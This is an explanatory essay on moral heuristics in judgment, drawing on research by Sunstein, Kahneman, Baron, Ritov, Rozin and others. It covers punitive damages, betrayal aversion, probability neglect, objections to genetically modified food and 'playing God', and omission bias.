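In American civil cases, a jury that finds against a company may order it to pay compensatory damages, which make up for the victim's loss, and punitive damages, which punish the company. One Alabama jury awarded $4,000 in compensatory damages and $4 million in punitive damages to a doctor who had bought a new BMW without knowing it had been repainted. According to the book *Punitive Damages*, another jury awarded no punitive damages in an identical case before the same judge.

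Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, tried to find out where such differences come from. They recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each ten short descriptions of cases in which a product had injured a customer. In every case the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated how much the company should be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group chose an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

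People agreed closely about punishment when they rated it on the six-point scale. The average ratings of men and women, of rich and poor, and of black, white and Hispanic respondents put the cases in almost the same order, with correlations of 0.96 or more. Women were slightly harsher than men, and individuals within each group still differed.

The researchers then estimated how much a verdict would depend on who sat on the jury. For each case they drew 12 answers at random and treated the median as the jury's verdict. They repeated this with new juries and measured how well the two sets of verdicts matched, with 1 meaning a perfect match. They did the same with juries of 30.

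| What the simulated juries decided | Match between juries of 12 | Match between juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| How outrageous the behaviour was | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| How severely to punish it | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| How many dollars to award | 0.42 | 0.80 |

In one case against a large firm, 95 percent of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

Psychologists know this pattern from experiments on loudness. If listeners may use any number they like, one may rate a sound 10 and another may rate it 200. When a louder sound follows, the first listener may say 25 and the second 500. They agree that the second sound is two and a half times as loud, but their numbers are very different because the scale has no upper limit and nobody has given them a modulus, a set number for the first sound. Jurors setting punitive damages have neither a modulus nor an upper limit, so even if they agree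 entirely that a company behaved appallingly, they still have to guess whether that means $1 million or $10 million.

Sunstein and colleagues could predict the whole sample's median award more accurately from a jury's punishment rating, converted into dollars by a standard formula, than from the jury's own dollar award. The typical error was less than half as large. The scatter in the dollar awards is mostly noise, which a larger jury reduces, but any mistake in the shared ratings would be a bias, which a larger jury would not remove.

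Exxon paid for this study while it was appealing $5 billion in punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, though the researchers said the company bore no responsibility for their conclusions. Real jurors also hear lawyers argue and know what the plaintiff is asking for. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found real awards fairly predictable when measured on a logarithmic scale, which treats a rise from $1 million to $10 million as equal to one from $10 million to $100 million. Sunstein and colleagues accepted this finding but pointed out that companies have to pay the dollar amount, which can still be hard to predict.

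Real jurors also talk to each other. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) describes a study in which about 3,000 people first recorded their own judgments and then deliberated in groups of six until they agreed. On a punishment scale from 0 to 8, deliberation made groups that leaned lenient more lenient and groups that leaned severe more severe. Dollar awards mostly went up. In a case about a defective yacht on which a man nearly drowned, the median individual favoured $450,000 and the median jury awarded $1 million. In 27 percent of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. One jury settled on $15 million after three of its members had proposed $10 million each and the others $200,000, $300,000 and $2 million. Discussion can bring out good reasons for a harsher verdict, but it is hard to see why all six members would so often have given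 those reasons too little weight on their own.

Sunstein and Kahneman (2007), in *Indignation*, interpret the results as attribute substitution, in which people decide how severe a punishment should be by consulting how outraged they feel. The evidence comes from 14 of the case descriptions. In one, a child was burned when his pyjamas caught fire, and the company knew that the fabric was not fire-resistant enough. For each case, the researchers multiplied the average rating of how outrageous the company's conduct was by the average rating of how much harm it did. The product correlated at 0.90 or more with the average award.

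Outrage and harm predict punishment very well, but this strong correlation doesn't show that people have substituted one question for another, because many philosophers think punishment should depend on how badly someone behaved and how much harm they did. We can distinguish substitution from that kind of judgment only in cases where, on some views, something other than the outrageousness of the act should change the punishment.

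### Punishment that ignores its effects

The chance of getting caught is the main example. Economists who study deterrence reason that a company will take proper care if it expects to pay for all the harm it does. Suppose a company causes $100,000 of harm each time it is careless, but only one victim in four discovers the cause and sues. If each victim who wins receives $100,000, the company pays for a quarter of the harm on average. To make it pay for all of the harm, the court must award each of them $400,000, of which $300,000 is punitive. In general, the total award should be the harm divided by the chance of detection, so wrongs that are harder to detect should carry higher penalties.

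People do not seem to reason this way. In two experiments in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade found that changing the chance of detection had no effect on the damages people awarded, and that substantial majorities rejected policies that would raise penalties for wrongs that are hard to detect and lower them for wrongs that are easy to detect. In *Why Do We Punish?*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) found that the punishments their 336 participants chose for ordinary crimes depended strongly on how serious the offence was, but not on how likely the offender was to get caught.

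People do not always ignore the chance of detection when they judge punishment. Baron and Ritov (2009), in *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment*, ran nine experiments, one of them with Israeli judges. The chance of detection made almost no difference when people saw cases separately, but a substantial minority took it into account when they saw cases with different chances side by side. Kim (2026), in *When does the chance of getting caught matter?*, found that people consistently recommended harsher punishment for property crimes when the offender was less likely to get caught. People can evidently think about deterrence, but they seem to do so less when someone has been hurt or when nothing in the question draws attention to it.

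Penalties can also do harm. In *Intuitions about penalties and compensation in the context of tort law*, Baron and Ritov asked students, retired judges, economists and others to set penalties for companies whose products, such as vaccines and birth control pills, had injured someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make the company try harder to produce a safer product. In another, it would make the company more likely to withdraw the product, leaving only less safe ones on the market. Most people set the same penalty in both versions. In a related study, people preferred to make a company clean up its own waste, which threatened nobody, when the same money could have cleaned up far more dangerous waste left by a company that no longer existed.

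A retributivist, who believes that wrongdoers should suffer in proportion to what they did, can accept all these results and deny that they reveal any mistake. On this view, a vandal does not deserve a longer sentence just because other vandals are hard to catch, and the economists' formula punishes the unlucky few who are caught for the offences of everyone who got away. Ilana Ritov, one of the two psychologists who ran the vaccine study, thought that this part of Sunstein's case confused unconscious influences with deliberate choices. People may well be unaware that their anger determines the size of the fine they choose, she argued, but when they refuse to consider the chance of detection, they are often deliberately applying a rule, and sophisticated respondents apply it too.

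So the charge of error against a consistent retributivist rests only on a conflict with a moral theory that the retributivist rejects. The charge is stronger against people who want punishment to deter, because they defeat their own purpose when they choose it on other grounds. Pizarro and Uhlmann, who proposed judging people by their own standards, cited work by Carlsmith and colleagues which found that people believe they punish to deter future criminals but choose the punishment according to the severity of the crime.

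The retributivist reply also covers the vaccine cases less well than the detection cases. If a fine drives a vaccine off the market, it harms patients who did nothing wrong. One can hold that the guilty must be punished whatever happens to the innocent, but that is a much stronger claim than that the guilty deserve punishment. Baron's impression was that most respondents had failed to notice the point about incentives rather than rejected it.

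### Cases judged alone and cases judged together

Kahneman, Sunstein, Schkade and Ritov found a problem with outrage that retributivists have to take as seriously as anyone else. They compared awards made in separate evaluation, where a person sees only one case, as a jury does, with awards made in joint evaluation, where a person sees both cases and can compare them.

One pair was the child with the burning pyjamas and a bank that lost $10 million through another bank's fraud. People who saw only one case awarded more in punitive damages for the fraud than for the burns, while people who saw both awarded more for the burns. Across several such pairs, awards for physical injuries were more than twice as large when people judged both cases together as when they judged one alone.

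The researchers think this happens because people judge a case by comparing it with others of the same kind. Readers compare the pyjamas with other dangerous products and the fraud with other frauds. They can therefore judge one company's conduct moderately bad for a maker of children's clothes, and another's very bad for a bank, without considering which is worse. The fraud case also puts a large number in their minds, the $10 million loss, and the burn case does not. People have to compare a child's injury with a bank's financial loss only when they see the two cases together.

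The same conduct thus receives a different punishment depending on what else the judge has just read, and this inconsistency is the basis for calling the judgments mistaken. Retributivism cannot justify it, because a punishment in proportion to the wrong cannot depend on which other case is in the file. The inconsistency alone does not show which award is mistaken. People who have seen the whole pattern tend to reject what they would have done case by case. When respondents saw both versions of Miller and McFarland's robbery, 90 percent said that the two victims should receive the same compensation, according to Sunstein and Kahneman. But joint evaluation is arbitrary in its own way, since pairing the burned child's case with a different one might have produced yet another figure.

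### Betrayal by people and by airbags

When a babysitter steals from a family, the family loses more than if a stranger had burgled the house, because it will also find it harder to trust the next babysitter. Sunstein thought this made it sensible to punish betrayals more severely than other wrongs. He also thought people overextend the rule, and he took his main example from experiments by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on products meant to keep people safe.

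Participants chose between two cars at the same price. Drivers of Car A had a 2 percent chance of dying in a serious crash. Drivers of Car B had a 1 percent chance of dying from the impact, and a further 0.01 percent chance that the airbag itself would kill them as it inflated. In 10,000 serious crashes, these figures work out as follows:

| | Deaths from the impact | Deaths from the airbag | Total deaths |
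|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Car B | 100 | 1 | 101 |

More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A, accepting 99 extra deaths in every 10,000 crashes. They understood the numbers, since people took the smaller risk when the choice was between 2 percent and 1.01 percent with no mention of betrayal. Koehler and Gershoff found similar preferences for vaccines and smoke alarms.

Calling the choice of Car A an error because it defeats its own purpose assumes that staying alive is the only thing at stake. Koehler and Gershoff themselves later denied this in a reply to Sunstein. They argued that when an airbag kills a driver, it can also leave the driver's family with a lasting distrust of car makers and safety agencies, and make people feel that the world is less safe and orderly than they had supposed. In one of their experiments, people's distress at a fatal airbag was linked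 to a sense that the social order had broken down. They agreed that nobody should sacrifice everything to avoid betrayal, but thought some sacrifice reasonable.

Car B saves 100 people from the impact and kills one with the airbag, so a person who prefers Car A must regard a death by airbag as more than 100 times as bad as a death by impact. That is hard to believe of a buyer thinking about their own death, which is equally final in either case. Harm to public trust might count for something, but 99 additional deaths would presumably damage people's sense of safety as well.

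The philosopher Paul Weirich raised a different doubt, about whether people use this heuristic at all. An airbag is not an agent, so it can't literally betray anyone. Patients also accept anaesthetics for their own protection, even though anaesthetics occasionally kill. Perhaps people resist the airbag for another reason, such as a general reluctance to cause harm by their own choice. Sunstein wondered whether the preference was a taste rather than a moral judgment, since people were choosing cars for themselves. He suggested asking them to choose for friends or relatives, and expected the same result.

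Betrayal by a person is easier to study without these complications. In 2004 the economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser used a game in which the first player could take a safe 10 points for each player, worth real money, or leave the decision to a second player. The second player could give both players 15 points, or take 22 and leave the first player with 8. In another version, a lottery chose between the same two outcomes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked first players how high the chance of the good outcome would have to be before they gave up the safe 10 points.

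A player who cares only about the average number of points should answer 2 in 7, or about 29 percent, because 15 points with that probability and 8 otherwise average 10. The answer should also be the same in both versions, but first players demanded a higher chance when a person would decide than when a lottery would. Bohnet and other colleagues later reported the same difference in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Some other experiments had the opposite result. The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found that, when the odds were poor, people were more willing to trust a stranger with their money than to bet it on a lottery with the same odds. They suggested that people feel obliged to treat a stranger as trustworthy, whatever they privately expect.

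Even if aversion to betrayal by other people turns out to be general, it is hard to call it an error, because a person may reasonably care whether they lost two points to chance or to someone who decided to exploit them. The trust game makes Sunstein's psychological claim more plausible because it shows a strong reaction that people could carry over to products. But an individual airbag's failure, unlike a betrayal in the game, does not involve anyone deciding to exploit the victim.

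### Probability neglect

Koehler and Gershoff's participants gave great weight to a chance of one in 10,000. Sunstein proposed in 2002 that this is common when an outcome arouses strong feelings. People then attend to how bad the outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He called this probability neglect. The underlying rule is to judge a danger by how it feels to imagine it, which often works because people have good reason to fear many frightening things.

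He relied partly on an experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had published the year before. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and asked others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were these:

| Outcome to avoid | If the chance is 1 percent | If the chance is 99 percent |
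|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance is 99 times as high in the second column as in the first. People offered 18 times as much to avoid the loss of money, so their offers rose with the odds, though less than proportionally. For the shock, they offered less than one and a half times as much. Someone who held both shock valuations would pay $7 to avoid a remote chance of a shock but only $10 to avoid a nearly certain one. They would pay $70 to remove ten separate 1 percent risks, although together these risks amount to about a tenth of one shock.

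This is self-defeating if the aim is to suffer as few shocks as possible for the money. Seven dollars could still be a fair price for someone who also wants to avoid dread, because waiting for a possible shock may be nearly as unpleasant at a 1 percent chance as at 99. That justification applies only to the person who would do the worrying. A government that spends its safety budget on frightening but remote dangers leaves more people to die of ordinary ones, and it may be able to reduce fear for less money by giving people accurate information. The answers were also hypothetical, and each group saw only one of the two chances, so the table does not show how one person would answer after seeing both.

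### Companies that weigh costs against lives

Sunstein uses two companies to test how people respond to probability when they assign blame. One company knows that its product will kill ten people, while the other exposes ten million customers to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Either could have removed the danger for $10 million per expected death, or $10 per customer.

Sunstein predicted that people would punish the first company more severely. Probability neglect alone does not explain this, because people who ignored how small the risk was should be furious with the second company too. The prediction makes sense only if the two descriptions arouse different feelings, because only the first makes people picture victims. The same tiny risk can therefore seem enormous when it arouses strong feeling, as with the shock, or negligible when it does not.

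The closest evidence is a 2000 study by the economist Kip Viscusi of how people judge companies that carry out a cost-benefit analysis before deciding on a safety measure. Suppose a car maker calculates that a precaution would cost $100 million and save four lives, and rejects it because it will spend at most $10 million per life. People tend to punish such a company severely, even if it places a high value on each life. They are more lenient towards a company that knowingly imposes a risk without estimating how many deaths to expect.

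Sunstein attributed this to what he called a cold-heart heuristic, a name suggested by Haidt. People condemn anyone who goes ahead with an action knowing that it will cause deaths. This rule works very well in private life, but governments also know that people will die when they build a motorway or license a coal-fired power station. Sunstein added that jurors see only the victim whom a $50 part would have saved, and not the millions of other buyers who would each have paid $50 for no benefit.

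His critics thought he had misdescribed the objection. According to Weirich, people know that safety has to compete with cost, but they resent a company that profits from a disregard for life. The psychologist Philip Tetlock argued that people treat some values as sacred, and that a person loses standing in a moral community merely by considering whether to trade them for money. On this view, someone who refuses to make the calculation is showing what kind of person they are, not merely taking a mental shortcut.

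Viscusi's companies differ in what they did and knew, not just in how they are described, so his comparison does not settle whether people would treat Sunstein's two companies differently. Punishing Sunstein's companies differently would come close to a contradiction, whereas punishing Viscusi's differently is a mistake only if one accepts the moral claim that expected deaths should matter more than the attitude behind them, or if the punishments defeat the purpose of the people who impose them.

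Companies may well avoid estimating how many people a danger will kill if they expect juries to punish them for it, and not measuring the danger does nothing to reduce it. An experiment with mock jurors cannot show how far real companies respond in this way. People do have reason to be suspicious when a company weighs its own costs against its customers' lives, since it keeps the money if it values those lives too low. But they should be at least as suspicious of a company that knew of a danger and chose not to find out how many people it would kill.

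## Naturalness and "playing God" in judgments of new technologies

People often object to a new technology without claiming that it will hurt anyone. They call genetically modified food unnatural, or accuse scientists who clone animals of playing God. Sunstein suspected that a moral heuristic lies behind each complaint. He considered "do not play God" the general rule, with each society deciding what it covers. He saw "do not tamper with nature" as a closely related rule that people in secular societies also follow. Both rules are usually sensible, since someone who alters a river or an embryo without fully understanding it may do irreversible harm. But Sunstein thought people also apply them when there is little evidence of danger.

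The two rules often condemn the same technology for different reasons. The rule about nature concerns the thing being altered, and the rule about God concerns whether the person has the standing to alter it. The Catholic philosopher Joseph Vukov, quoted in Our Sunday Visitor's *Technology results in ‘playing God’ if it denies reality*, thinks playing God means taking on a role that humans cannot fill, not meddling with forbidden things. A pilot study in *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) found that people separate the two ideas. They regarded driving a car that emits carbon monoxide as tampering with nature but not playing God, and airline executives' conspiring to fix prices as the reverse.

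### Natural products and their identical copies

In 2004 the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues reported two studies of how students and a representative sample of American adults choose between natural and artificial foods and medicines. People often gave health as their reason for preferring natural foods. But the great majority kept their preference when told that the natural and artificial versions were equally healthy or effective, and more than half kept it when told that the two were chemically identical.

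A label alone can produce the preference. Today's Dietitian's *Consumers Willing to Pay More for 'All-Natural' Labeled Foods* (2025) reports that shoppers in a virtual grocery store expected better quality from peanut butter labelled "all natural" than from the same product without the label, and would pay more for it. PsyPost's *People overwhelmingly choose natural products, from chocolate to drugs* describes research by the psychologist Brian Meier, who found the preference in people's actual choices as well as their answers to hypothetical questions.

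Rozin also asked people waiting at Philadelphia's main railway station to rate the naturalness of water from 0 to 100. The rating for spring water fell by about 30 points if someone had removed its minerals and put them back, or had added minerals and taken them out, even though the water ended up identical to the original. Its acceptability, rated on a similar scale, fell by only 5 to 8 points. Tomato paste lost about 20 points for naturalness and 16 for acceptability when someone had added sugar and then removed it.

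People therefore seem to use "natural" to mean that humans have not interfered with a thing. Naturalness in this sense depends on a thing's history, so two identical jars of tomato paste can differ in it. In *Actually, natural is neutral*, Scott and Rozin accept this and place the error in what people infer from naturalness. People tend to think a natural vitamin is safer than a synthetic one, even after reading that the two are chemically identical. But plants themselves produce 99.99 percent, by weight, of the pesticides that people eat, and these natural pesticides are about as likely to cause cancer as commercial ones. The United States banned ephedra, a shrub sold in herbal weight-loss remedies, only after dozens of deaths. *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature* likewise reports that people rated some natural products above artificial ones that are in fact better.

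These are mistakes about facts. Like the viewer who blames the wrong driver for a car crash, a parent who refuses to give a child a synthetic vitamin because it seems dangerous has made no moral mistake. An experimenter testing whether people also object to artificiality itself must first remove the belief about danger. Telling participants that two products are identical may not remove it, because, as Scott and Rozin acknowledge, some people may not believe that a natural and a synthetic vitamin can ever be truly identical.

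Beliefs about safety seem to explain much of the preference. Scott, Rozin and Small found in *Consumers prefer “natural” more for preventatives than for curatives* that people want natural products more for preventing an illness than for curing one. People expect natural products to be gentle but weak, which suits someone who is still healthy. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and more potent, the pattern reversed.

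### Absolute opposition to genetically modified food

If people object to unnaturalness itself, evidence of safety should not change their minds. Scott et al. (2016) asked a representative sample of Americans about genetically engineering plants and animals. Opponents counted as absolute if they agreed that it should be prohibited "no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 64 percent were opposed, and 71 percent of those opponents were absolute. Absolute opponents also felt more disgust than other opponents at the thought of someone eating genetically modified food (5.5 against 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9). This disgust was a response to the practice being judged, unlike disgust at something unrelated, such as a bad smell in the room.

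Taken literally, the absolute answer means banning a crop that would save millions of lives at almost no risk. It is hard to believe that nearly half of Americans want that. The same questions classed 72 percent of the sample as absolutely opposed to fishing in a way that kills dolphins, so people who agree with the absolute answer may just be expressing strong disapproval.

Critics soon disputed the result. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, calculated that perceived harm explained 30 times as much variation in the absolute opponents' moral judgments as disgust did. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016), in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, rejected this criticism. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, linked absolute opposition to a tendency to feel creeped out by strange events rather than to disgust. They regarded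 feeling creeped out as a form of fear.

A more basic objection is that many people misunderstood the question. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* reports five studies in which the share of absolute opponents fell almost to zero once the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not give a valid answer. Most opponents were willing to welcome genetically modified food when the researchers helped them imagine a world in which it was safe and useful. The screening could have removed some real absolutists, since a person who thinks that benefits are irrelevant may refuse to consider a hypothetical about them. But the opponents who changed their answer for the imagined world can't have opposed genetic modification regardless of its consequences.

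Supporters of genetically engineered food also give absolute answers. In *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof (2023) gave 484 German opponents three absolute statements and 152 supporters mirror images of them, such as that genetically engineered crops should be allowed however great the risks and small the benefits. On average, opponents agreed with 2.3 of their three statements and supporters with 1.4 of theirs. Some supporters probably didn't mean their answers literally, since few can want to keep a poisonous crop on the market.

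Inbar, who had helped run the original American survey, later reached a similar view. In a sample of 3,025 Germans, Inbar and Waldhof (2022), in *Mitigating consequence insensitivity for genetically engineered crops*, found that people who called risks and benefits irrelevant often answered further questions in ways that did not fit an unconditional ban or permission. They concluded that such people are expressing a strong moral belief, not literally endorsing a policy. Most opponents still give the absolute answer. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025), in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, report that 81 percent did so in the United States, 87 percent in Germany and 93 percent in France.

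Opponents of a new technology give different kinds of reasons when they explain themselves in their own words. *Is gene editing an acceptable alternative to castration in pigs?* describes a survey about editing pigs' genes to prevent boar taint, an unpleasant smell in the meat of some uncastrated males. About 38 percent of the opposition rested on an objection, usually a moral one, to any genetic modification. One participant found it outrageous to change a living being's genes to suit the consumer market. Others said nobody yet knew all the consequences. Surveys that only count opponents combine these two groups, although new evidence of safety would address only the second group's concern.

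### Aversion to playing God

Waytz and Young asked one group of Americans how much each of 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and asked another group how morally acceptable each one was. Procedures rated higher on playing God tended to be rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50. In a second study, 365 people answered both questions about four practices. The correlation was −0.45 for genetically modified organisms, −0.43 for childhood vaccination, −0.25 for drones that fire missiles autonomously, and −0.17 for technologies that contribute to climate change.

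These correlations do not show that people condemn a practice because they think it involves playing God. The second study defined the phrase partly as interfering in matters beyond the "(appropriate) sphere of human influence", so anyone who applied it to vaccination had already come close to calling vaccination wrong. People can also use the phrase to express ordinary objections. Nautilus gives the example of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist whom critics condemned for playing God after he edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. A critic could object, without mentioning God, that he had exposed the girls to unknown risks.

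Waytz and Young tried to rule out fear of risk as an explanation by describing two ways of manipulating processes inside human cells. One was established but had known risks, and the other was new and reduced those risks. The 494 participants still rated the new procedure as less morally acceptable (5.08 against 5.26 on a scale from 1 to 7) and as involving more playing God (3.36 against 3.09). The result for science recurred in a follow-up with 903 people, but they rated a new way of sentencing drug offenders as more acceptable than the established one, so they weren't simply averse to anything new.

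The differences are small, however, and both medical procedures were on the acceptable side of the scale. Readers may also have doubted that a new way of manipulating cells was really safer, because new treatments can have unexpected side effects. That doubt is much less likely to arise about prison sentences, so fear of unknown risks could explain both results.

### Repugnance, familiarity and unknown risks

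The bioethicist Leon Kass gave the best-known defence of these reactions in a 1990s essay on human cloning. He argued that there is wisdom in repugnance, and wrote, "Shallow are the souls that have forgotten how to shudder." People recoil from the idea of a woman giving birth to a genetic copy of her dead father, or of parents replacing a dead child with an exact copy. Kass thought they recoil because they sense, before they can give an argument, that cloning violates something they rightly value, and not merely because it is strange.

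Sunstein took no position on whether cloning is wrong, but he thought Kass was describing heuristics. Kass's examples call up vivid images of abuse, and people then judge cloning by its resemblance to Frankenstein's experiment. Kass is right that people can detect a wrong before they can explain it. But repugnance is evidence of a wrong only if it responds to wrongs more reliably than to strangeness, and his examples can't show that it does, because they are strange as well as disturbing. Some of them also contain an argument that doesn't depend on repugnance. If parents conceive a child to replace a dead one, the child may suffer from the comparison.

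Sunstein pointed out that societies grow used to some kinds of tampering with nature, such as in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. The procedure is no more natural now than when it began, so if people objected to its unnaturalness and now accept it, they seem to have been reacting to its novelty. Kass could answer that they have merely forgotten how to shudder. A stronger answer is that they have learned from experience, because many healthy children have since been born this way. Anyone who had objected because of unknown risks would have had good reason to stop.

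A better test would make a technology more familiar without providing any evidence that it is safe. Waytz and Young came close to this by asking some people to describe a time when they or someone else had played God, and others to describe making a meal. The examples of playing God included running a small business, giving birth, and deciding which garden insects to kill. People who wrote about playing God then rated 19 scientific procedures as slightly more acceptable than the meal group did, averaging about 4.05 compared with 3.82. They had learned nothing new about cloning, so their change of view is hard to justify. But Waytz and Young excluded anyone who could not think of an example, which left 217 and 208 people in the two playing-God groups and 318 in the meal group. People who can recall playing God may already be more relaxed about science, although Waytz and Young report that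 the unequal numbers did not explain the result.

Caution about unknown risks is also a good defence of the rule about nature. People have eaten many natural foods for generations, so a shopper with no other information can reasonably treat "natural" as a rough sign of long testing. Comstock, in *Ethics and Genetically Modified Foods*, rejects the claim that genetic modification is wrong in itself but sees some merit in precaution, though not enough to give up such crops altogether. The defence weakens as direct evidence accumulates. In a 2015 survey that Scott et al. cite, 88 percent of members of a large American scientific association considered genetically modified food safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Precaution also applies to any new crop, including conventionally bred ones.

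### Error or value

Someone may accept that an artificial product is equally safe and still prefer the natural one. When Rozin challenged people's claims about health, many said that natural things are "just better". This could be moral dumbfounding, as with Julie and Mark, but every justification has to stop somewhere. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy because her husband never wore or touched the copy, and analysing the gold could not prove her wrong. If naturalness also depends on a thing's history, people can value it in the same way.

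Simons (2022), in *Playing God*, discusses Sandel's argument that human genetic engineering erodes people's appreciation of human abilities as gifts, and with it their humility and solidarity. Sandel may be wrong about these effects, but someone who shares his concern can object to a perfectly safe procedure without confusing safety with naturalness.

This reply treats the alleged error as a value, and as with the footbridge intuition, the preference's persistence does not show which it is. Researchers would first have to find people who really believe that the natural and artificial versions are equally safe, rather than assume that everyone accepts what the questionnaire states. They could then ask those people whether they endorse their remaining preference or would rather be rid of it. Someone who finds the synthetic vitamin vaguely sinister and wishes it didn't seem so has something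 like a Müller-Lyer illusion, while someone who stands by the preference has at least a candidate for a value.

We can also check whether a person's objections are consistent. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) explains that breeders can now make the same single-letter change to a plant's DNA either by editing the gene directly or by causing random mutations with radiation or chemicals and searching for the one they want. Most national regulators treat the second method as conventional breeding. A person who values freedom from human interference should object to both plants on learning how they were produced. Someone who objects only to the edited plant, and can't say what makes radiation more natural, is more likely to be reacting to the words "genetic engineering".

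People can give too much weight even to a genuine value. Waytz and Young told 306 people that golden rice, which scientists have modified to supply vitamin A, was the better of two remedies for vitamin A deficiency, then asked them to divide 30 cents between charities promoting each one. People with a stronger aversion to playing God gave slightly less to the golden rice charity, although the link was weak and not statistically significant after controlling for politics, religiosity and belief in God. Shoppers who prefer natural peanut butter pay extra for it themselves, but when someone opposes golden rice for being unnatural, the harm falls on malnourished children, who may not share that value.

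## Harm by action and harm by omission

Opposing golden rice does not make any child ill, but it may help to leave vitamin A deficiency untreated. People tend to judge harm that a person causes more harshly than harm that a person allows. Psychologists call this omission bias when the allowed harm is equal or greater. The judgment resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion more closely than most other candidate moral illusions because it is strong, common and hard to shake, but many philosophers think it is correct.

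### Vaccines and salad dressing

In 1990 Ritov and Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from flu. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. A parent who only wants the child to survive should accept any rate below 10. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most people's answers were well below 9. These participants accepted about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average, and some accepted none. If the vaccine killed 7 in 10,000, a parent whose limit was 5 would refuse it and leave the child facing the larger risk from flu.

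*Reluctance to Vaccinate*, the original account of this research, reports that people were even more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine could harm only children in a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test could tell them whether their child belonged to the group.

These choices were imaginary. To study real ones, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent 200 questionnaires to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the childhood pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. Mothers who showed omission bias were more likely to resist the real vaccine. But the magazine's readers may not be typical parents, and mothers who already distrusted vaccines may have answered the imaginary question accordingly.

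Spranca, Minsk and Baron used a simpler story in 1991. John, a club tennis player, can beat the professional Ivan Lendl only if Lendl is ill. He knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it before John speaks, and John keeps quiet. Of the 33 people who compared the endings, ten thought it worse to recommend the dressing and the other 23 saw no difference. Nobody thought it worse to keep quiet, as one would expect if the ten answers reflected a bias rather than noise.

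Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated recommending the dressing as more immoral than keeping quiet, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), which combines 21 samples, finds a similar average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, but with wide uncertainty (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. It is also not universal. Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss research suggesting that people sometimes prefer harmful acts to harmful omissions, or simply prefer whatever is normal.

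Baron and Ritov call omission bias a bias because it stops people from getting the outcomes they want. They do not claim that people who show it are breaking a rule they accept, and they note that people show it even when they are aware of it. Their argument works well for the flu vaccine, since the same child faces the risks of both the vaccine and the flu, and the parent wants that child to live. A parent who refuses the vaccine because she dreads causing the death herself spares her own feelings by leaving the child at greater risk. The argument is weaker when the victims are different people. Some critics of seeding hurricanes to weaken them objected that a seeded storm would hurt people whom the original storm would have missed, even if it did less harm in total. These critics may care about who gets hurt as well as how many.

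### Why acts seem worse

Sunstein argues that people are usually right to condemn harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions, because acts tend to involve worse motives and more certain harm. A murderer normally wants the victim to die and makes sure of it, while a bystander who ignores a drowning stranger may wish the stranger no harm, and someone else may come to the rescue. Sunstein thinks people go wrong when they still condemn the act more severely in cases where the motives and the harm are the same.

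Many people think a doctor may, at a patient's request, withdraw life-sustaining equipment but not give a lethal injection. American constitutional law draws a similar line. Sunstein saw no morally relevant difference between the two cases. The psychologist Christopher Anderson pointed out that an injection also causes death more directly, while withdrawing equipment lets a natural process take its course. A person who distinguishes the cases may be responding to one of these features rather than to the difference between action and omission.

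The tennis experiment partly supports Sunstein. Jamison and colleagues found that people thought John's recommendation was more intentional than his silence and did more to cause the harm. The more intentional and causal they thought his conduct was, the more immoral they considered it. But in both endings, John hopes that Lendl will fall ill. Someone who reads only about his silence may wonder how firmly he meant it, and would then be guessing what John was thinking rather than applying a moral rule about omissions.

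People also mind harm less when it is indirect. Ziano and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with pushing someone off a swing, which is direct, and sawing through the branch that holds it up, which is indirect. They cite Royzman and Baron's finding that omission bias was weaker for indirect harm. Many people think it unacceptable for a drug company to sharply raise the price of a cancer drug, but acceptable for it to sell the rights to a smaller company that it knows will do the same. Sunstein (2013), in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, reports that this difference disappears when the same people see both cases, so it looks like an ordinary bias and not an illusion.

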